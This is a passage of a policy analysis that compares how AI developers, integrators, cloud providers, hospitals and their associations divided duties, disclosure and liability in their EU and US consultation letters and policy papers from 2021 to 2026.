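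If most signatories only used AI, the letter would be clear evidence against the prediction. Manufacturers may have thought that strict rules would raise prices or keep the best models out of Europe. But another initiator, former French minister Cédric O, was a co-founding adviser to the model developer Mistral AI, and the letter was written on behalf of companies that develop models as well as those that use them. A researcher would need to assign all 150 signatories to tiers to judge how much the letter counts against the prediction.

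Individual companies outside the developer tier also complained about their own duties. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Uber told the Commission it was "problematic" to class all AI used in employment as high-risk without looking at each case. Uber uses such systems to manage its drivers, so it had an obvious reason to object. It was asking for less regulation and, in the quoted remark, did not ask for developers to take over the duty.

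DIGITALEUROPE (2023) similarly opposed Parliament's plan to make deployers assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights. It called the assessment duplicative and didn't propose giving it to anyone else. The final Act kept a narrower requirement, mainly for public services and for companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Banks and insurers therefore have a direct stake in what developers and integrators tell them.

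It would be useful to know whether they have asked for more of that information, and whether large integrators such as SAP and Salesforce want the same things as the DIGITAL SME Alliance. None of the European letters compared here comes from a bank, an asset manager or a large integrator, so the evidence on downstream companies comes largely from associations and one open letter.

Researchers could also compare these groups' feedback on the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital laws, but only some questions are suited to this. The Omnibus's main change to the AI Act postponed the duties on high-risk systems. A developer, an integrator and a bank could all support a delay without wanting to shift their duties to other companies. The proposal to drop companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI wouldn't shift that duty to other companies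 either, because the Commission wanted governments to encourage such training instead. Feedback on information sharing or on the boundary between a model and a system would be more useful for comparing tiers.

### Who should pay for harm

The AI Act creates duties but doesn't specify who must compensate an injured person. The EU addressed that question in a revision of its Product Liability Directive and in a separate AI Liability Directive.

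The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the victim can't show that the manufacturer was careless. When the Commission began considering in 2021 whether the directive should cover software, Google opposed a general extension. Google's *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules* warned that people could become liable for problems they neither knew about nor influenced. It gave the example of someone using a general translation system to translate medical advice, which the system's maker never intended.

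Google proposed treating software as a "quasi-product" only if people use it like a product and it could physically injure someone or damage property. Its example was software that already counts as a medical device. A company selling a diagnostic tool would face strict liability, but the developer of a general model inside the tool might not. This would leave liability further downstream, although Google didn't put it that way.

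Yet Google spent most of the submission asking for less liability for everyone. It also wanted to protect the operators of AI systems when another party caused an accident, and thought that victims should generally still have to prove what caused their injury. Based on the cost example, we would expect this sort of letter from a company that still hopes to stop a rule altogether.

Google also argued against new liability on the grounds that the AI Act's documentation and transparency duties would make it easier for victims to find out what had gone wrong. A year later, it told the Commission that the Act's transparency rules would be difficult or impossible to meet for general-purpose systems. These positions are compatible if the duties apply only to the finished high-risk product. But victims would then depend on documents from an integrator that, as the DIGITAL SME Alliance complained,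 can't see how the developer made the model.

The revised directive, adopted in 2024, went against what Google wanted. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a person injured by a faulty medical tool may be able to claim from both the integrator and the model developer. The companies can't use a contract to remove that person's right to compensation, but they can still dispute how much each of them pays.

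The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who had to prove fault, by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the directive an early casualty of the Commission's drive to cut regulation, but it doesn't identify a company that asked for the withdrawal. Without letters on the proposal from developers, integrators and deployers, it isn't possible to tell whether the tiers disagreed about it or all welcomed its withdrawal.

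## Letters to the United States on general AI policy

The four federal consultations compared here all asked open questions, so American companies had no draft clauses to amend. The first two came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a part of the Commerce Department that advises the president and doesn't regulate AI companies. In April 2023 it asked 34 questions about how to hold those behind AI systems accountable (NTIA, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, 2024). In February 2024 it asked about models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. In February 2025 the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain, and that autumn it asked which federal rules were hindering AI.

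A company gives up little by accepting a duty in reply to an open question, because no agency is about to impose that duty. Companies that still hope to avoid any rule may also send similar letters, as in the cost example, so we should expect less conflict between tiers here than in Europe.

### Duties and liability in the 2023 docket

NTIA (2023) received roughly 1,447 comments on accountability. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* counts only 52 from corporations and 31 from industry groups, with 1,262 from individuals. Imbue, an AI company that had sent its own comment, found that corporations and their associations generally wanted self-regulation. Johnson & Johnson, which would probably count as a deployer, asked the government to encourage industry to regulate itself. ADP, which sells payroll software, also preferred self-regulation. Neither company tries to move a duty to another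 tier in the passages Imbue quotes, so those passages would get no direction score.

Anthropic was more specific. In Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), six statements allocate responsibility, in one reasonable coding:

| Anthropic's position | Recipient | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should register large training runs with their government in advance | Developer | Information | Accepting |
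| Advanced models should go through red-teaming by outsiders before release | Developer | Testing | Accepting |
| Governments should require tests of all models against a risk threshold, once one exists | Developer | Testing | Accepting |
| Companies should disclose how they evaluate their systems, and the results | Developer | Information | Accepting |
| Companies that build commercial products on a model should expect some liability for harm from their particular uses | Integrator | Liability | Away |
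| Lawmakers should divide liability among developers, deployers and end users, case by case | Several tiers | Liability | Shared |

Anthropic scores −1 on duties and +0.5 on liability, the same liability score as in Google's 2025 paragraph. Together these give an overall score of (1 − 4) ÷ 6 = −0.5, which makes Anthropic look keen to take on responsibility despite its position on liability. Anthropic argued that developers can't predict or control everything that customers do with a general model, so developers should share liability rather than carry all of it. It suggested that the split could depend on how much a customer had altered the model and on how carefully companies vet their customers and users. A developer that sold to anyone without checking might then carry more of the liability.

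The fourth row of the table is easy to misclassify. Anthropic asked for disclosure by "companies deploying AI systems", but developers often use "deploy" to mean releasing their own model. A keyword search would count this as a demand on businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, when it may be a demand on developers.

OpenAI also accepted duties in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), where it supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A licence could require developers to assess risks before release and to adopt strong security. OpenAI said that licensing computing providers as well could help with enforcement, which would place a duty on cloud providers. It didn't discuss liability, but it said that it requires its customers to obey the law and its usage policies, so its contracts already place conditions on companies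 downstream.

Both developers went beyond the documentation duty that the cost argument predicts they would accept. They may have believed that the most capable models were dangerous enough to need such rules. But the duties they proposed would have fallen mainly on a few companies, and a licence can also keep competitors out. The letters don't show which motive mattered more. Carvão and colleagues found that OpenAI emphasised speed in its 2025 Action Plan letter. Tier doesn't explain this change, because OpenAI was still a foundation model developer.

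Salesforce, an integrator, is quoted in the NTIA's report as saying that companies like it make general tools for low-risk purposes, and that customers are responsible for deciding how to use them. It also said that only the customer knows how great the risk is to the people affected. This fits half of the prediction for integrators. In the quoted passage, Salesforce asks nothing of the companies that train foundation models, but the NTIA chose the passage, and Salesforce may have asked something of them elsewhere in its letter. Salesforce also called itself an "AI developer", which shows why a company's tier should not be assigned from how it describes itself in its letter.

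*Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, from the software association BSA, asked Congress to require developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, in which a company reviews the harm its own system could do. BSA wanted the assessments kept confidential, except from regulators conducting an investigation. It opposed compulsory outside audits because auditors had few agreed standards to follow. Most of the 38 members it listed sell business software, so it probably counts as an association of integrators, although Microsoft, IBM and Oracle were also members.

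BSA and Anthropic disagreed about letting outsiders test AI, but Anthropic was writing about highly capable general models, and BSA about any software put to a high-risk use. Their disagreement may therefore not reflect their different places in the supply chain. A rule limited to the most advanced models would have affected few of BSA's members.

### What the NTIA concluded

NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (March 2024) found good reasons in the comments for holding each end of the chain accountable. Developers make the critical early decisions and have knowledge that nobody else has. But a system's effects depend on how and where an organisation uses it, some risks can't be found before release, and customers may alter a model or use it in unintended ways. Many commenters wanted accountability to follow a system through its whole life, with each company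 answering according to its role.

The agency concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable. It wanted developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to tell developers how they have changed it and what happened in use. In the hospital example, the developer would warn the hospital about omissions by the discharge tool, and the hospital would report the missed allergy to the developer. The recommendation addresses the lack of information that each side used as an argument for regulating the other.

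The NTIA largely left courts, agencies and legislatures to decide who should pay. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) lists open questions, including whether liability should depend on fault and whether companies better able to identify and reduce risks should bear more of it. Legislators in Illinois and other states have since taken up part of the question. The NTIA did point to the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which proposed preventing software makers with market power from using contracts to disclaim all liability. Small integrators and deployers should want this kind of rule.

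The NTIA also explained that a duty to disclose information can make liability claims easier to bring, because people harmed by an AI system may not know that it was involved or may be unable to prove it. The attorneys general of 23 states and territories asked for disclosure of the key elements of high-risk systems. A company that expects liability claims has a reason to resist detailed disclosure even if writing the documents would cost it little. But the NTIA noted that companies facing a lawsuit can benefit too, because they learn which precautions a court is likely to accept.

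The agency's footnotes cite both industry and outside groups making the least-cost argument. The App Association, which represents small software companies, said that those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have incentives to do so. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, wanted liability to fall at the level best placed to prevent or reduce harm, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar proposal. The last two had no AI product to protect, so a regulator shouldn't treat the argument itself as a sign of self-interest. Which tier a company says is best placed reveals much more about its interests.

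### Who answers for a model that anyone can download?

The consultation on open model weights drew 332 comments (NTIA, 2024). It is a good test of the control principle because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or see who is using them.

Google keeps the weights of its main Gemini models private and publishes those of its smaller Gemma models. In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google argued that developers can't verify what people do with an open model, so whoever is closest to the product's end use should usually be responsible when someone misuses it. In the discharge example, that could be either the hospital or the software company, since Google didn't define "closest".

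Google also accepted duties for developers. It wanted them to test open models before release, and wanted arrangements to ensure that they follow good safety practice. It suggested that developers of the most capable models might have to offer them through a controlled service for an extended period, without major safety incidents, before publishing the weights. For some future models, it favoured a strong presumption against publishing the weights at all.

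Google's argument about end use is reasonable for harm that depends on a customer's choices. If a fraudster removes a model's safeguards and uses it to write scam messages, the developer may have had no way to stop that fraud. But the developer did decide to publish the weights, and Google writes in its own letter that this is usually irreversible and lets others remove the safety measures. Under the control principle, the developer would answer for the decision to publish, even if somebody else answers for the fraud. The party closest to the end use may also be a criminal nobody can find, or a small company that can't pay.

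A year later, in its Action Plan letter, Google extended this argument to developers in general, including those that host their own models and can cut off a customer's access.

Meta, which had committed more to open models, also asked the government to focus on "responsible deployment of all models", whether or not the weights are public (Axios, 2024). This is consistent with the prediction that developers of open models will push hardest to move responsibility downstream. However, Meta doesn't specify in the quoted sentence who should make deployment responsible. It also deploys its own models in its own apps, so a coder couldn't fairly count the sentence as shifting responsibility away from Meta.

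### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud companies have long used the phrase "shared responsibility" to describe how they divide security work with their customers. If a hospital rents bare computers, the provider protects the building, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart, and the hospital protects its own programs, accounts and data. If the hospital rents a finished email service, the provider takes over most of the software, but the hospital still decides who gets an account. This division lets both sides check who was responsible for preventing a breach, such as a break-in using a nurse's stolen password.

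Microsoft (2024) carried the phrase over to AI in its letter on open weights. One table sets out who carries the risk when a developer offers a model in different ways:

| How people get the model | Who is responsible for risks from its use |
|---|---|
| They download the weights | Those who use it |
| They use it through a hosted service | Developer and users share responsibility |
| They can't, because only the developer uses it | The developer |

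"Users" here includes both companies that build products on the model and the people at the end of the supply chain. For the middle row, Microsoft refers readers to guidance for customers of its Azure cloud service and doesn't explain in the letter how the duty is split, so the entry is too vague to count as a shared duty.

The idea is also harder to apply to AI than to passwords. A fixed division of tasks works well for risks that the parties can separate in advance, but an omission like the missing allergy may arise only when they connect the parts, even if everyone has done their assigned tasks.

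Microsoft said in its letter that policies should put the burden on those best able to bear it, such as companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, which would move responsibility downstream. But it also wanted developers to assess risks before releasing a model, preferably under voluntary frameworks. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, it said that governments could require a licence for the model "or the environment running it". Microsoft runs such environments, so it was considering a duty on cloud providers like itself, as OpenAI had a year earlier.

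Microsoft also acknowledged that a customer with a duty to report malicious use may depend on the hosting company for the information, but didn't ask for a rule requiring the host to provide it.

These positions don't fit the prediction that cloud providers will present themselves as neutral infrastructure, and neither does the Senate testimony of Microsoft's president in September 2023. Smith (2023) supported requiring developers of AI systems to know their customers, their cloud and their content. Knowing one's customers resembles the screening that, under the prediction, cloud providers wouldn't volunteer for. However, this was testimony rather than a comment letter, and Smith proposed the duty for developers, not cloud providers. In its letter to the 2023 docket, according to CMSWire, Microsoft wanted rules suited to each layer of the technology and enforcement of existing law, particularly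 for finished applications.

Microsoft's letter is weak evidence of what cloud providers want, because a duty on one part of its business may relieve another part. A letter from a company that only rents out computing power would be much better evidence.

Other organisations use the same phrase more loosely. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, called risk management a shared responsibility across the AI supply chain, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Members in every tier could support that statement without agreeing on who should do what.

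### What each company can know

BSA had described only developers and deployers in its 2023 letter. In June 2026, BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* added integrators, and described what each role can usually know:

| Role | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it built its model or system | How other companies use it |
| Integrator | What it changed in the model | How the developer built the model, or how customers use the product |
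| Deployer | The facts of its own use | How the developer trained the tool |

BSA concludes that a company's responsibilities should fit its role, so that no company has to do something outside its control. It compares this to the distinction between controllers and processors in privacy law, as it did in its 2020 paper.

The description is broadly accurate. It matches what Cobbe and colleagues found about how little each company can see of the supply chain, and it would help a legislator avoid a rule that nobody could follow. Adding integrators is also an improvement, and it suits many of BSA's members. A company that called itself a "developer" in 2023, as Salesforce did, had to accept that developers know how their systems work. As an integrator, it can say it doesn't know enough about either the model it buys or how its customers use the product.

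BSA divides work unevenly among its roles. It says a foundation model developer can describe issues in the model's design and training, then lists six things the deployer is best placed to do, including arranging human oversight, reviewing outputs and receiving complaints. It gives no comparable list for integrators, which choose the model, write its instructions and design the screen that a doctor sees.

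BSA also treats gaps in knowledge as facts the law should adapt to. But some of those gaps exist because companies withhold information, by contract or by commercial choice. A law could require developers to share test results with integrators, who would then know more and could reasonably take on more responsibility. The NTIA had recommended that kind of exchange two years earlier. BSA's paper doesn't discuss it or liability.

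The App Association covers similar ground in more detail, for thousands of small software companies. The App Association's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) gives separate tasks to each of these roles:

- A foundation model developer should assess bias and safety problems, document what it did about them, and explain the risks of adapting the model.
- A company whose platform lets others use and customise models should test for problems that this may introduce. Many cloud providers run platforms of this kind.
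- Companies that build tools for a particular field should meet its standards, specify appropriate uses and design the product so that people can act on its output safely.
- Deployers should follow the instructions, arrange work so that staff don't act on faulty output, and let people override automated decisions.
- End users should take the required training, review output where relevant and report errors.

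Of the documents discussed so far, this one comes closest to the strict prediction for integrators. The association wants developers to deal with faults in the model and deployers to deal with misuse and poor oversight, arguing that each has the relevant knowledge and ability. It also accepts work for its own members.

The framework has one general list for all developers, two lists for companies that build field-specific tools, and four for the other roles. If each list is treated as one statement, the four for other roles count as moving responsibility away, the two for field-specific tools as accepting it, and the general list as sharing it, so the score is (4 − 2) ÷ 7 = 0.29. If the platform companies are members too, the score falls to zero.

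Either score may overstate how much the association's members would have to do. The framework describes "roles" without specifying which should become legal duties, and the association recommends that requirements on small AI companies depend on demonstrated harm. A small integrator could therefore have a long list of good practices but few enforceable duties until harm had been demonstrated. The association doesn't request the same condition for large companies, so its position depends on company size as well as tier.

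The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, whose members faced detailed duties under the draft AI Act, wanted the law to require developers to make their models compliant before selling them. The App Association, whose members faced no comparable federal law, asked mainly for a sensible division of work and light regulation. The cost example predicts this difference, but the two associations also differ in members and history, so the comparison can't establish that the draft law caused it.

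### The App Association's letters to the White House

The association used its framework in reply to both of the White House's 2025 requests. The App Association (2025) urged the White House to adopt it in the Action Plan as the basis for "shared responsibility". In October, its *Comments of ACT* (2025) repeated this proposal in reply to the consultation on regulatory reform, and asked for regulations to promote an "appropriate distribution of risk and liability". That phrase would be too vague to count by itself, because every company thinks its preferred distribution is appropriate.

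The association attached the framework to its October letter and asked the White House to align with it, so anyone coding the letter should include the attachment. The two letters make the same case, so together they give little more evidence about integrators than one would.

The October consultation was unlikely to reveal much conflict between tiers. The White House asked which federal rules hinder AI innovation, inviting companies to name burdens they wanted removed. Most of the association's other requests could have come from a developer or a hospital. They were for clearer or lighter rules, such as waivers and pilot programmes that would let companies use AI under existing safety law.

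### Google's plan for the most advanced models

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) separates the duties of the most advanced developers from the rules for everyone else. It is a policy paper, not a comment letter, but it covers developers' duties in more detail than the company's earlier letters to the NTIA and the White House.

Google proposes a regulatory organisation that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. A company would have to join once it had developed a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Google has long disliked using computing power to identify such models and still calls the measure insufficient. But it would accept a threshold of 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, until experts can write one based on what a model can do.

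Each member would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, confirm that it had followed the framework. Independent auditors could check each member's procedures every year. Google seems to accept these duties for its own tier, but it isn't clear how binding they would all be. The white paper compares the new organisation to bodies that write and enforce binding rules, but the company's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as "voluntary". A coder who read only the white paper could easily record a different position from one who read only the announcement.

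The auditors' final reports would go to the organisation in confidence. A medical software company could read the developer's published framework but might never learn what the auditors found. Google would accept more scrutiny by a regulator without necessarily giving downstream companies the information they need to manage their own risks.

For everyday products, Google would mostly rely on existing law, with additions such as protections for children who use chatbots. It acknowledges that AI raises new questions about assigning responsibility under long-established law, but it doesn't say whether the developer, integrator or deployer should pay for harm. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) objects that most existing laws require a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution. When harm arises from the software and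 decisions of several companies, the injured person may be unable to show who is responsible.

That objection is strongest for harms that build up gradually, such as when automated tools repeatedly rank a job applicant too low. It is weaker for the patient with the penicillin allergy, who has a definite injury and can at least start with the hospital. But the hospital would have to trace the cause of the omission, and the audit reports that might help would be confidential.

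## Letters from American hospitals and banks, and from their suppliers

Most of the American letters discussed so far came from companies that make or sell AI. Hospitals and doctors, who use it, got their own consultation in December 2025, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. One of the ten questions in the Federal Register notice concerns legal problems such as liability and indemnification (a promise to cover someone else's losses), but only for AI that isn't a medical device. That question would probably cover the discharge summary tool but not software that looks for tumours on scans.

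HHS had already decided it wanted more AI in clinical care and invited people to name the obstacles. This gave hospitals a reason to say that unclear liability stops them from buying AI, and several did. They may well have meant it, but a customer would also say this to get better terms.

The number of letters HHS received is unclear. Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public*, a law firm's summary, puts the total at nearly 500 when the consultation closed on 23 February 2026, and Healthcare Dive reported "hundreds" in June. The Federal Register's page showed 7,330 in July. A backlog or a letter-writing campaign could explain the difference, and a researcher would need to know which before calculating what share of the docket they had read. The letters below come from associations, so they show what hospitals and doctors ask for jointly and may hide differences between members.

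### What hospitals ask for and what they accept

The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) represents more than 1,000 for-profit hospitals and health systems. In one reasonable coding, its letter has six statements that allocate responsibility:

| The Federation's position | Recipient | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of commercial AI should answer for harm that a flaw in the tool causes | Developer | Liability | Away |
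| Developers should have to market their products truthfully | Developer | Information | Away |
| Developers must tell users when a tool needs human oversight and what its limits are | Developer | Information | Away |
| Hospitals and doctors answer for the care they provide | Deployer | Liability | Accepting |
| Clinicians must check AI output and make the final decision | Deployer | Monitoring | Accepting |
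| Developers should help users to monitor a tool's performance over time | Developer and deployer | Monitoring | Shared |

The score is (3 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.17, so the Federation leans only slightly upstream. Its separate scores are +1 for information, 0 for liability and −0.5 for monitoring. Google's paragraph to the White House scored nearly the opposite on two of these, with −1 for information and +1 for monitoring. Both organisations want the developer to explain the tool and the deployer to monitor its use. They could probably agree on a rule requiring this, but they might disagree about how much the developer must explain.

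Hospitals usually use "developer" to mean whoever sold them the tool. In the discharge example, that is the medical software company, an integrator, and the hospital may not know whose model the tool uses. Hospitals' letters can therefore show that they want someone upstream held responsible, but seldom whether they mean the integrator or the foundation model developer.

Some of the Federation's other requests would relieve hospitals without shifting the work to anyone else, so they don't affect the score. It asked HHS not to class hospitals as developers, even when they build AI tools for their own use. It also asked HHS to exempt organisations already covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from any new rules on disclosure and patient opt-outs. Software companies outside HIPAA would still have to comply. The Federation supported a general form of consent and openness about how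 hospitals use AI, but it objected to individual opt-outs because a hospital would have to run a second set of procedures without AI for the patients who refused.

The Federation wanted payment rules to treat a hospital's own tools like commercial ones, provided they met the same standards of evidence and performance. This is somewhat inconsistent with the request about in-house tools, because a hospital could claim payment as if its tool were a commercial product without taking on a commercial developer's duties. The evidence requirement reduces the inconsistency, since the hospital would still have to show that its tool worked.

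Hospitals that build AI tools also have a developer's reasons to dislike regulation. The Federation wrote that developers "must" provide guidance, but it opposed broad regulation of AI that isn't a medical device and wanted HHS to issue non-binding advice, without "rigid responsibility splits". The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 members, took a similar position in its letter to the White House's 2025 consultation on regulatory reform. AHA (2025) stressed that developers need to keep testing their models, but supported voluntary standards for that testing. The prediction was that deployers would ask for duties on their suppliers. These two associations want more from suppliers, but they are much less keen on making it compulsory.

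### Doctors, hospitals and insurers

The Federation's promise that clinicians will make the final decision counts as accepting responsibility, because doctors work in the deployer's tier. But the Federation represents hospitals, and its promise places the responsibility on doctors. If a doctor who isn't the hospital's employee signs a faulty discharge summary, the promise could help the hospital argue that the doctor should pay.

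Doctors' organisations put the point differently. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions accepted that the licensed clinician is ordinarily responsible, but said responsibility becomes unclear when the clinician had no part in designing, validating or choosing the tool. The hospital usually chooses the tool. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2026) cited its 2024 survey with the investment firm Rock Health, in which many primary care doctors reported little or no involvement in selecting AI tools. Under the control principle, the doctor would be responsible for signing a draft, and the hospital for buying the tool and for how many drafts a doctor has to sign in a shift.

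Hospitals also disagree with health insurers about the use of AI to decide whether to approve treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations* reports that the American Hospital Association told HHS a clinician should be involved whenever an insurer refuses all or part of a claim for care. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents doctors' practices, wanted insurers to be open about their use of AI.

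The direction score misclassifies these demands. Insurers and hospitals are both deployers, so a coder who followed the rules would record that the hospitals were placing the duty on their own tier, and would mark them as accepting responsibility when they are asking someone else to take it. For a docket like this one, coders should record which kind of deployer would have to act, and leave out demands that one kind makes of another.

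The Alliance of Community Health Plans accepted some of these duties for insurers. The alliance recommended human review when AI contributes to a refusal, explanations for patients and doctors, and continuous checks for bias and errors, Healthcare Innovation reports. In return, it wanted protection from having to repay money if a plan or hospital had used AI in good faith and followed federal guidance.

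### Protection for a careful buyer

The Health IT End-Users Alliance (2026), a coalition of hospitals, doctors and health information professionals, went furthest in moving responsibility upstream. It said that healthcare providers shouldn't be liable for an AI tool's performance if they had evaluated it in good faith and taken steps to deal with any problems. It applied the least-cost avoider argument to developers, saying they are "often best positioned to prevent harm" because they know how they built the tool, how it works and what it is for.

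The Alliance also wanted developers to explain how their tools make predictions, disclose what they do with data, meet the same privacy standards as hospitals, and take primary responsibility for security. Including the request on liability, the Alliance made five statements moving responsibility away from hospitals and none accepting it, for a score of +1. A coder who treated the evaluation as a duty hospitals accepted would get (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

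In the earlier cost example, suppose the doctors' check, which costs the hospital 10 and removes 30 of the expected harm, qualifies as a good-faith precaution. Under the exemption, the hospital does the check and owes nothing more. If the developer is liable for the rest, it spends 20 on testing and pays for the remaining harm of 10. The total is 40, the lowest possible, and the hospital pays only 10 of it. But if the developer isn't liable either, it has no financial reason to test, and patients bear the remaining harm of 70.

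So the proposal depends heavily on a second rule that makes the developer pay, and the Alliance didn't quite ask for such a rule. It asked HHS to find the "appropriate balance of accountability" and said that policies must reflect the developer's position, but an injured patient would need a firmer requirement than that.

The timing of the evaluation would also matter. A hospital might test the discharge tool carefully in January, and the developer might release an update in March that shortens the summaries. If the shorter summaries left out the allergy, the January evaluation would not have caught it. Many practices may not manage even the first evaluation. In a January 2026 poll of 328 medical group leaders that MGMA cited, 20% had formal AI policies or oversight structures, 22% were developing them and 56% had none. Unless small practices got help, an exemption for careful buyers would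 favour large hospitals, which can document that they were careful.

Other health organisations proposed dividing liability instead of exempting providers. The AAFP wanted a framework for doctors and developers to share liability. Because most liability law is state law, it suggested that HHS work with state legislators' organisations and medical societies on a model law. The AAMC (2026), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, said that states could divide fault among AI developers, suppliers of electronic record systems and healthcare providers, as happens when an aircraft's automation fails. It came closer than the other groups to distinguishing integrators from developers, because it named the suppliers of record systems separately.

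Neither organisation suggested how large each share should be. A law that made the developer liable for only a tenth of the harm would still count as sharing liability, but under that law the developer in the cost example would save money by not testing.

### Who should secure the system?

The AAFP and the Alliance made the same argument about cybersecurity in nearly the same words, in letters dated a day apart, so it counts as one piece of evidence here. Both said that developers are best placed to prevent and respond to attacks because they have direct access to a system's code and infrastructure, and that users shouldn't be liable for failures they can't control. This is a fair use of the control principle, because users would still bear some responsibility for failures they can control, such as a clinic letting a thief use a nurse's password.

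The American Hospital Association asked HHS to hold suppliers that handle patients' data to the same privacy and security standards as hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the association also wanted HHS to withdraw a proposal to tighten its security rule, which included a requirement to restore systems within 72 hours of an attack. If HHS did both, the shared standard would be lower than the one it had proposed.

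In its 2025 letter, the AHA opposed compulsory cybersecurity requirements for hospitals and preferred voluntary ones, arguing that the main risk came from other companies' technology. It reported that health data breaches affected 259 million people in 2024, up from 27 million in 2020, and that most reported breaches came from attacks on organisations other than hospitals, including software suppliers. This is a better reason to regulate suppliers than to exempt hospitals, which also hold the data.

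### Information that a hospital can't get by itself

The most consistent request in these letters is for information. According to Healthcare Innovation, the American Hospital Association told HHS that developers may treat parts of an algorithm as proprietary, which makes it hard for hospitals to spot flaws, differences between the training data and real patients, or a decline in performance over time. The AAMC likewise said that users often lack the data to understand how a tool works, and that this makes using AI riskier for hospitals while nobody knows how courts will assign liability.

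Hospitals and developers do disagree about disclosure. Google had offered documentation but opposed broad disclosure that might reveal trade secrets. The hospitals complain that trade secrets can cover exactly what they need to know. A hospital can, and perhaps should, test the discharge tool on its own records, but it can't learn from those tests what the developer changed in the last update or which faults turned up before release.

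Doctors' practices were partly defending existing federal certification rules, which required makers of health record software to give users information about AI tools that support clinical decisions. HHS had recently proposed to loosen these rules. MGMA warned that practices would then have to do more evaluation themselves and might face more liability. The AAFP said that deregulation in general lowers developers' costs but leaves buyers to work out whether a product is any good, which is hardest for rural clinics and others with few staff.

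The AAFP proposed a national registry of AI tools used in clinical care, with performance information in a standard form, and a structured label, similar to a medicine's, that doctors could read inside the record system. It also noted that developers release new AI products every six to seven months, while producing evidence about them often takes 18 to 36 months. At that rate, a tool could go through two to six new versions before a study of the first one was finished. A registry would therefore need developers to report changes, because outside researchers would always be behind.

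Hospitals keep asking their suppliers for detailed test results, which suggests that they want to use the information and don't just want someone else to pay. A hospital that only wanted to escape liability might not want results showing missing allergies, because it could hardly claim later that it didn't know about the problem. However, the information would also help a hospital show that the supplier was at fault.

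The letters fall between the two possibilities. The five health organisations covered most fully here (the Federation, the Alliance, the AAFP, the AAMC and the American Hospital Association) all want suppliers to reveal more. Only the Alliance asks for providers to be free of liability for a tool's performance, and it attaches a condition. The Federation accepts that hospitals are responsible for care. As predicted, the organisations try to shift responsibility to their suppliers, but not all of it, and they agree most about things that only suppliers can provide.

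### What suppliers told HHS

The comparison with suppliers is one-sided because it sets the letters from hospitals and doctors against only one supplier association's position on responsibility. Sheppard Mullin lists AI developers among the commenters, so there are more supplier comments to compare.

The Consumer Technology Association (2026) represents more than 1,200 technology companies, four-fifths of them small businesses and start-ups. Its health members make products such as AI-powered glucose monitors. Asked about liability, it said that responsibility for errors is often unclear between the developer and the deployer, and that there are no widely accepted methods for monitoring AI after release. It asked for a risk-based framework built on existing powers, transparency and industry standards. It did not say who should be liable, and the letter gets no score under the codebook.

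That silence is hard to interpret. An association whose members include both makers and users of AI may be unable to agree on who should pay. It may also see no advantage in raising the subject with a department that wanted to promote AI. The hospitals also called unclear liability a barrier, but they said who should bear more of the liability.

The Consumer Technology Association disagreed more openly with the hospitals about the role of doctors. It said it was a misconception that clinicians consistently get the best results on their own, and it expected AI to replace some clinical work soon. Its argument was about adoption and payment, but it also bears on liability, because the Federation's division of responsibility relies on a clinician making the final decision. If the clinician no longer does the work, a hospital can't offer that check in exchange for the developer's documentation.

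A fuller comparison could start with AdvaMed (2026), the association of medical device makers, which complained to HHS in a 17-page letter that outdated Medicare rules keep patients from new technology. The telemedicine association ATA Action (2026) would be less useful for separating the tiers, since it drew on the views of both clinicians and AI developers. Letters from companies that supply hospital record systems would be the most valuable, because these integrators contract directly with hospitals and the hospitals' requests would mostly apply to them.

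### How HHS summed up

HHS presented its conclusions at a public event on 25 June 2026, naming three needs it had heard about: better coordination between its agencies, support for organisations adopting AI, and ways to evaluate and compare tools (HHS, 2026, transcript). It didn't include liability, although Sheppard Mullin had found that multiple commenters raised uncertainty about accountability and liability for AI outside the medical device rules.

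Liability law belongs mostly to the states, which may be why HHS left it aside. Meeting the third need would give hospitals part of what they wanted. A public benchmark could show that one discharge tool leaves out allergies more often than another, without requiring developers to reveal how the tools work. But it wouldn't show how a tool had changed since it was tested, or settle who compensates a harmed patient.

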